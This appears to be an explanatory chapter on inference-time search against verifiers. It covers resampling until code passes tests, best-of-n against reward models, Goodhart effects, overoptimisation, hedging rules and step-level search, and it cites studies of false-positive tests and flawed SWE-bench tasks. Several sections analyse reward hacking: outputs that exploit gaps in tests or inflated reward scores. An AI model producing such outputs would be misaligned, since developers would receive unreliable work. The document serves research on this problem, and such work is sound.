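Suppose a system draws answers from a model one at a time and delivers the first one that passes the tests. Each attempt is correct with probability p. Correct answers always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- It is correct and passes, with probability p.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
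- It is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

After a failure the system tries again with the same odds. Whichever attempt finally passes, the probability that it is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With f = 0.05, the accepted answer is correct with probability 0.69 if p = 0.1 and 0.97 if p = 0.6. A model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will therefore beat the model with p = 0.1, however many attempts the weaker model gets.

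Extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes. With p = 0.1, the system delivers a correct answer about 55% of the time if it is allowed up to ten attempts, and 69% of the time, which is the limit, if it is allowed up to a hundred. Coverage at a hundred attempts is almost 100%, but in 31% of cases the system stops at a wrong answer first. Drawing all hundred answers first and picking at random among those that pass would give the same 69%.

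### Weak and strong models on the same tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Other researchers had written extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. They analysed at least 200 programs from each model per HumanEval exercise and, for most models, 50 per MBPP exercise. The models ranged from small ones such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o, the strongest.

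The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not have matched its accuracy even with unlimited attempts. Exercises with poor tests caused most of the effect, but such exercises were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

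Stroebl and colleagues speculated that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests. But Iyengar (2026), in a later analysis of the same programs, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, estimated f, the chance that a wrong program passes, and found that it rises with the strength of the model. On HumanEval, it was 1.5% for Vicuna 7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Strong models' mistakes are probably more often near misses, such as forgetting the case of an empty list, which a short test suite can easily miss.

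These findings are compatible because the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes. For illustration, a model that is right 90% of the time with f = 0.31 has a limit of 0.97, while one that is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015 has a limit of 0.88. The weaker model does worse even though the tests are far more likely to catch each of its mistakes. An error rate measured on one model's answers can therefore be badly wrong for another's.

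### When another attempt does more harm than good

A wrong program that passes its tests may go into use and cause damage, whereas a system that finds no passing program can report failure. To account for this difference, Stroebl and colleagues gave a system one point for delivering a correct program, nothing for delivering no program, and a penalty for delivering a wrong one. They tried penalties from zero to eight points and up to 200 attempts per exercise. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they deducted no points for making more attempts. With a penalty of four points, it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested this way. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

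Later attempts are riskier because most of the easy exercises are already finished. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model whose figures are based on Llama 3.1 8B. They assume that 58% of exercises are easy and the language model gets them right 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt at a random exercise, the chance of accepting a correct program is 56% and the chance of accepting a wrong one is 11%. A third attempt happens only if two programs have already failed the tests, and by then about 97% of the remaining exercises are hard. On that attempt, the chance of accepting a correct program falls to 15% and the chance of accepting a wrong one rises to 21%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does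 good, the system should stop after two attempts.

This result depends heavily on the penalty. Without one, extra attempts never reduce the expected number of correct programs, and Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate how large the penalty is in any real use. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama family, which could therefore benefit from many more attempts when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference. People wrote all of the tests, so a developer who has to rely on tests written by a model may face a different error rate.

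The false positives also had worse style. In a separate experiment, the prompt asked for one of four things: either of two naming conventions, short lines and functions, or a comment on every line. For every model and all four measures, programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less often than correct programs did. No test checked style, so the better style of correct programs was a side benefit. Stroebl and colleagues did not measure whether style gets worse with more attempts, although that would be expected if the share of false positives also grows.

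### Errors that repeat

The formula for the limit changes slightly if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. If correct answers pass with probability t, the limit is

tp / (tp + (1 − p)f).

Taking the majority verdict of several checks can raise this limit but, like repeated pairwise comparisons, it can make results worse when the checks share a bias. Iyengar proves that extra checks lower the limit whenever they increase f by a larger factor than t.

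On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers each passed at least six of eight language model judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The rate of correct final answers hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate with 64 candidates.

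Different models also tend to fail on the same problems. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had failed independently on MATH, splitting the attempts between them would have added about five points, but the actual gain was 1.6.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, accounts for these correlations when dividing a fixed budget among models, attempts and checks. It first estimates how hard the tasks are, how much the models' failures overlap and how often the verifier errs, using a pilot set of tasks with several attempts at each and a reliable verdict on every attempt. It then chooses the division with the highest predicted success. On new tasks, SPLIT came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

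Some of that advantage comes from weak baselines. The rule of always using the strongest model trailed SPLIT by about 12 points on MATH with a simulated verifier, mainly because a single attempt by that model exceeded the smallest budgets, so the rule returned no answer. With real tests on CodeContests, the same rule trailed by only 0.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The pilot is also a serious restriction because it requires someone to know which answers are truly right. SPLIT can therefore correct for a weak test suite only where a better standard already exists. Iyengar acknowledges that if the benchmark's definition of correctness is flawed, the method will optimise for that flawed target.

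### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also fail correct programs, usually because they depend on a detail that the task never specified. Stroebl and colleagues consider this the less serious error, since a system can keep drawing until a correct answer passes. That is true with a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong answer. But if the tests also accept some wrong programs, each correct program they reject gives a wrong one another chance to pass. In the example with p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, rejecting half of the correct programs lowers the limit from 0.69 to 0.53.

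Such tests were common in SWE-bench Verified, even though engineers had screened its 500 problems for this fault in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the benchmark.

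The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, one task is to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working solution with a different function name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three faults.

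GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly require, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI found signs that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

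The replacement had similar faults. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unusable and withdrew its recommendation.

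This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The true figure may well be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong program that passes leaves no such record. The earlier audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was even less suited to finding false positives. OpenAI has an interest in blaming bad tests for its models' failures, although anyone can confirm an example like `get_annotation`.

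### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Even tests that judged a program's behaviour perfectly would miss much of what developers want. In a shared project, a maintainer reviews a change before deciding whether to merge it into the main code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with this kind of review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's changes passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed changes for 15 of the tasks and judged that none could be merged as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two were badly written in other ways. One also failed to do what the task required. METR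 estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had taken per task. The sample is very small, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is stronger evidence. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had merged, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the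 tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Changes rejected for the first two reasons are false positives in the ordinary sense, and a better test suite could catch many of them. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that many rejections were for these reasons rather than style. Low quality includes wordy code and departures from a project's conventions, which tests of behaviour can't detect.

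METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had a single attempt with no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. However, maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid work and found that they did on only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's much higher figure came from problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are likely to be more common.

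Between mid-2024 and late 2025, test scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share of changes fit to merge. This is weak evidence that tested qualities improved more than untested ones. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, it shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, and it reversed on one of the three projects. Untested qualities can also improve. Most of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, was in code quality. The trend is also across successive models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model gets more test-time compute.

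The formula for the limit gives a rough idea of that if "correct" now means fit to merge. If a fifth of an agent's attempts are fit to merge and another fifth only pass the tests, then p = 0.2 and f = 0.25, and the limit is 0.5. With enough attempts, nearly every delivered change passes the tests, but only half are fit to merge. That is still better than the initial 20%, but more attempts can't raise the share above half, because selecting by test results can't distinguish one passing change from another.

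When people call a task checkable, a program usually checks only some of the properties they want, and search selects for those. The other properties improve only if answers that pass also tend to have them. In METR's first study, they hardly did. Formatting or typing problems affected 75% of the changes that passed the tests and 73% of those that failed, while documentation problems affected 75% and 89%. Only four changes passed, so these percentages are very uncertain, but they show no sign that selecting by tests makes the untested qualities worse. Goal substitution would require the tested and untested qualities to conflict, as speed and readable code do in the accounting example.

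## Maximising a score that only partly tracks the goal

Many verifiers give a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. A reward model might rate one policy memo 7.2 and another 7.4. A system that draws n memos and keeps the highest-scoring one can always draw more in search of a higher score. Whether the memos also get better depends on how closely the score tracks quality, especially among the highest scores.

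### How correlation limits the gain

Suppose a model writes many answers to one prompt, and each answer has a score and a true quality, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each follows a bell curve, and answers with score s have an average quality of ρs.

Let m(n) be the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The answer that best-of-n selects has an average score of m(n), so its average quality is

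ρ · m(n).

Suppose ρ is 0.95 on a task with a good automatic checker and 0.3 on a hard-to-check task such as writing policy memos. The table gives the improvement over a single answer, in standard deviations of quality.

| Answers drawn | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.08 | 0.97 | 2.11 |

Both tasks improve, but the gap between them grows with the number of answers. Matching the gain from ten answers at ρ = 0.95 would take roughly a million answers at ρ = 0.3.

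The gain from picking the highest-scoring answer depends on how well the score correlates with quality among a single model's answers to a single prompt. A reward model may be good at distinguishing a strong model's memos from a weak model's and still be nearly useless for ranking a hundred memos by the same model. The gain also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If all hundred memos are about equally good, an improvement of 2.38 standard deviations is small in practice.

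### When the score leaves out part of the goal

Now suppose the goal's value is A + wB, where w is the weight on B. In the accounting example, A could be the program's speed and B how easy it is to maintain. The scorer measures only A. Suppose also that A and B have a correlation of −0.4 among the programs the model writes, because faster programs tend to be harder to follow.

With a hundred programs to choose from, A rises by 2.51 standard deviations and B falls by 0.4 × 2.51, or 1.00. In general, the value of the goal changes by

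(1 − 0.4w) · m(n).

If the owner cares equally about speed and maintainability (w = 1), the goal gains 1.51. If maintainability matters three times as much as speed (w = 3), the goal loses 0.50 even though the score rises by 2.51. The gain becomes a loss at w = 2.5.

This loss is goal substitution, and it can occur without any intent in the model. The model would write the same hundred programs if nobody selected among them, so the harm comes entirely from the selection rule. At w = 3, selecting from two programs already gives a worse result on average than writing only one, and each additional program makes the expected result slightly worse.

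Selecting for A lowers B only because the two are negatively correlated. If they were unrelated, as tested and untested qualities seemed to be in METR's small study, B would stay at its average however many programs the system drew. If some of a model's attempts are more careful than others, those attempts may be better on both A and B, and selecting for A would then improve B too.

### Goodhart's law

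The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He held that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it in order to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this can happen:

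- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise.
- **Extremal:** the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything more.
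- **Adversarial:** other people or systems with their own goals exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal effects, so both can occur when a program picks among answers from a fixed model. The correlation formula describes the regressional effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. Because of this effect, the selected answer is worse than one would expect from its score, but in the simple model with normal noise, quality still rises with the score. Quality can rise and then fall only if the relation between score and quality changes among the highest scores.

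### Scoring errors with heavy tails

An answer can get a very high score because it is very good or because the scorer has overrated it. If the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a top score usually requires high quality. But some errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge ones occur occasionally. The most likely explanation for a top score may then be a single huge error, in which case the score is little evidence of quality.

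*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as n grows without limit, the quality of the selected answer approaches its maximum if the errors are normal. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, quality levels off below the maximum. With much heavier tails, it returns to the average for a randomly chosen answer. The proofs assume that quality has a maximum and that the errors don't depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already reported this contrast in simulations with up to 65,536 draws. Quality rose steadily with normal errors, but with errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution it never rose clearly above its starting level. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that with power-law errors a measure can become negatively correlated with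 the goal.

Errors that depend on an answer's quality can do more harm. If the scorer's errors vary most on bad answers, the very highest scores come from bad answers. Best-of-n can then do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. Gui and colleagues found this in simulations, including one in which the scorer's ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

Average accuracy can hide the problem because selection depends on so few answers. Let u be an answer's score percentile, from 0 to 1. For a random answer, every value of u is equally likely, but for the best of n the probability density is n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. If Q(u) is the average quality of answers at percentile u, the average quality of the selected answer is

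V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

At n = 64, the selected answer is in the top 1% of scores almost half the time, so a scorer that ranks the other 99% perfectly can still make best-of-64 fail through errors in that top 1%.

The effect of heavy tails may appear only with a large number of answers. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with up to 512 answers, quality began to fall when the tails were very heavy but was still rising when they were mildly heavy, even though their theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A developer who has tested up to 500 answers therefore can't assume that quality will keep rising at 5,000.

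### How far selection can change a model's answers

Best-of-n can select only from the answers the model has drawn. If the model gives some answer with probability p, that answer appears among n draws with probability at most np, so selection can make it at most n times as likely. For example, if one answer in a million is disastrous, best-of-100 returns such an answer for at most one prompt in ten thousand on average, however high its score.

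Researchers often measure the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers a system delivers, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection made each one. For best-of-n with no tied scores, the formula for the density of u gives

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this is 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, so ten times as many answers add only about 2.3. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that the expression is an upper bound for real language models. The true change can be much smaller, and it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

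This slow growth makes best-of-n gentler than training on the same score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids severe forms of the catastrophic failure that training can produce, in which the score rises very high with no gain in quality. The proof covers a broad class of heavy-tailed scores but not power laws. It bounds only the score, so it doesn't establish that quality improves. A limit on rare answers also doesn't prevent the loss in the two-part example, because the programs selected there are ordinary ones that are fast and somewhat hard to read.

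### Overoptimisation in the 2022 experiments

The classic measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Comparing score with quality at many values of n would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of the pairs, and then used the smaller models to select answers. The answers came from versions of GPT-3.

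The gold score first rose and then fell as n grew. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Under the formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The decline is gradual because the divergence grows slowly with n. If quality peaked at n = 100, about three-quarters of the gain would remain at n = 10,000, and the gain would not disappear until n reached about five million. Overoptimisation by best-of-n can therefore waste a lot of computation before it makes answers worse than they would be without selection.

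Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection raised the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same divergence, so the risk of over-optimisation came mainly from the reward model.

Gao and colleagues prove that normally distributed noise alone can't produce the fall, and they attribute it mainly to the extremal effect. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so a reward model learns to favour length even well past the point where extra length helps.

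These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models are old and the gold score came from a model. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. If the gold score had not measured maintainability, their curves would not have shown it falling.

### A proof that too many answers can hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how much quality best-of-n can lose to errors in the scorer. Put quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ε be the scorer's typical error on the model's answers, meaning the square root of the average squared error. Selection can make any answer up to n times as likely, so it can multiply the average squared error by up to n and the typical error by up to √n. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall from the quality one is aiming for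 is at most about

C/n + √n · ε,

where C is large if the model rarely writes answers that good. The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because they also give the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at about n = 160, where it is 0.19. At n = 10,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

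This is an upper limit on the loss, so a particular scorer may do much better. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow with √n. They also prove that even with the ideal n, best-of-n can do worse than other methods that use the same scores.

Their alternative is a pessimistic rule that gives less weight to extreme scores. It sets a threshold based on the scores and a caution setting β, ignores answers below the threshold, and picks one of the rest with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Best-of-four always picks the last one. With β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.33, and the rule picks the last answer 58% of the time, the third 33% and the second 8%. Because β limits how much likelier the rule can make any answer, drawing more answers no longer increases the selection pressure towards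 high scores. If β is right for the task, the rule's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules using a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

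| Task and rule | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 gave clearly worse GSM8K answers than no selection, and the pessimistic rule prevented this. Many of the other differences between the rules are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but not the best n for best-of-n. Changing the rule changed results by at most seven points, whereas changing the reward model changed the best-of-8,192 result on MATH by 38 points.

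Huang and colleagues suspect that the rules performed so similarly because every answer was either right or wrong. Their theory implies that a well-chosen n is close to optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference when quality is a matter of degree, but they did not test this thoroughly.

### Hedging against the winner's curse

In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, an effect called the winner's curse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to the highest-scoring answer. They argue that as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Gui and colleagues later proved a weaker result, that true quality under best-of-n changes direction no more often than the curve of quality against score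 percentile does. This guarantees at most one change of direction only if that curve has at most one.

Khalaf and colleagues recommend hedging, which means selecting less aggressively than the scores alone would justify. One method, soft best-of-n, picks an answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Another method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and picks the one with the highest score. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between raising the score and limiting changes to the model's output, and it has only one setting to tune.

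Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses the setting using a sample of answers whose score and true quality are both known. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the point where slightly stronger selection would no longer change average quality. For best-of-n, this is where the slope of V(n) is zero.

One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt, with scores altered so that the ranking was reversed at the top and correct everywhere else. Even when only the top 5% were affected, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n once n reached about 50. A more realistic experiment used small reward models, trained on labels from a larger one, to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some cases, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Hedging kept quality near its peak in cases where it otherwise rose and then fell. When the score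 was at odds with quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which turns selection off.

### How often real reward models fail this way

Gui and colleagues looked for overoptimisation in published data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were no worse than average. The other six were all on the programming set MBPP+. There, accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B was highest when it selected from two programs, and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points when it selected from 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion weights, any selection lowered accuracy, and the largest loss for each model was between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

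Overoptimisation therefore seems uncommon on tasks with answer keys, at least at this modest scale, but serious where it occurs. The data can't show how common it is on hard-to-check tasks, because all five tasks have answers that a program can grade.

### Whether stopping early solves the problem

There is good evidence that stopping at the peak or hedging limits the damage when quality rises and then falls. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a maximum number of answers for each combination and tested that limit on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with using all 32 answers. Across all 65, the average gain was less than one point, because most had no problem to fix. Soft selection did about as well.

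In the two-part example, stopping early achieves little because the score leaves out something important. At w = 3, the best policy is to draw one program and not search, which avoids the loss of 0.50 but gains nothing. Search becomes useful only with a better measurement of the goal. If a scorer could measure the whole goal perfectly, the best of a hundred programs would gain 6.91 on the same scale. Even a poor scorer, with a correlation of 0.3 with the whole goal, would gain 2.07.

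Choosing when to stop also requires a measurement of true quality. HedgeTune needs one, as does Gui and colleagues' limit, and the ideal β in the pessimistic rule depends on the size of the scorer's errors. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid needing one by estimating how heavy the tail of the scores is and selecting more cautiously when it is heavy. They report improvements on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But you can't tell from scores alone whether the highest-scoring answers are good or overrated. When Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit would help, the predictions scored 0.36, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure that used known correct answers scored 0.98. Gui and colleagues did not test Hsu and colleagues' method, which uses a different statistic.

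The strongest argument for hedging on hard-to-check tasks is that it needs far less human judgement than training a scorer. A developer has to choose only one or two settings, and experts could judge a sample of answers once. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in quality of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 judgements at each of two settings, and more if the experts disagree. That is expensive but feasible. Khalaf and colleagues suggest replacing the experts with a stronger reward model or a language model judge, but either could leave out the same qualities as the original score.

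Other remedies also give partial protection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, combining several reward models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With 75 candidates, no single setting gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

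Drawing more answers doesn't give the scorer information it lacks, so improving the scorer may be a better use of the budget. In a hypothetical example from Emadi's *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), the same budget covers either ten answers and a less accurate selector or six answers and a more accurate one. The set of ten contains a correct answer 89% of the time, compared with 74% for the set of six. But the more accurate selector returns a correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the less accurate one.

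## Search steered by a verifier before the answer is finished

Best-of-n uses as much compute on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on one that is right throughout, because the verifier scores only finished answers. Steered search avoids this waste by dropping weak attempts while the model is still writing them.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on human judgements. A model built from GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems with one step per line, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

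The PRM learned to predict these labels. A solution's score was the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct, so a solution with three steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.98 scores 0.84. The product slightly favours short solutions. A solution with ten steps at 0.97 scores 0.74, while one with twenty steps at 0.98 scores 0.67.

Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. It beat majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The three methods ranked in the same order on 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

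That comparison is unfair because the two reward models were trained on different data. But step labels also produced better reward models in a controlled experiment at a smaller scale, where the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people. Lightman and colleagues think this is because a step label shows where the mistake is. Nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error somewhere, so labelling another one wrong gives an outcome model little information.

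### Beam search with two branches kept

Beam search is a common way to steer a model's reasoning with step scores. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The model writes four candidate steps, and the program keeps the two with the highest scores. The model then writes two continuations of each, which gives four candidates for the next round. The scores in this example are invented.

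| Round | Continues from | Candidate step | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | A: 33 of the numbers are multiples of 3 | 0.80 | keep |
| 1 | – | B: 20 of the numbers are multiples of 5 | 0.75 | keep |
| 1 | – | C: Go through the numbers one at a time | 0.40 | drop |
| 1 | – | D: 3 + 5 = 8, so count the multiples of 8 | 0.02 | drop |
| 2 | A | A1: 20 are multiples of 5, and 6 of those are also multiples of 3 | 0.90 | keep |
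| 2 | A | A2: Another 20 are multiples of 5, which makes 53 | 0.15 | drop |
| 2 | B | B1: 27 multiples of 3 are not multiples of 5 | 0.85 | keep |
| 2 | B | B2: Another 33 are multiples of 3, which makes 53 | 0.10 | drop |
| 3 | A1 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 0.97 | final |
| 3 | A1 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 49 | 0.05 | final |
| 3 | B1 | 20 + 27 = 47 | 0.96 | final |
| 3 | B1 | 20 + 27 = 37 | 0.04 | final |

The program now has four finished solutions. It can choose an answer by adding up the scores of the solutions that reach each one, which gives totals of 1.93 for 47, 0.05 for 49 and 0.04 for 37.

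The model wrote twelve steps, the same number as in four separate three-step solutions, but none of them continued from the miscounts in A2 and B2. The search also dropped C, a slow method that would have worked. The search never returns to a dropped branch, so it loses an unusual approach if the scorer rates it too low.

### When steering helped and when it backfired

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on MATH, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They first tried a process reward model (PRM) trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels, but its errors were easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They suspected that a PRM trained on labels for GPT-4's solutions did not work well on PaLM 2's.

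New human labels would have been expensive, so they estimated each step's value automatically. The model completed the solution 16 times from each step, and the label was the share of completions that reached the right final answer. A score learned this way predicts whether this particular model will succeed from that step, not whether the step is valid, so a sound approach that the model can't finish gets a low score. The method also needs an answer key for the training problems, so it replaces human labels only where final answers are easy to check.

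Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them, and searched with budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets and often worse at large ones. The average hid large differences between the groups:

- On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not.
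- On the next two, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n.
- On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

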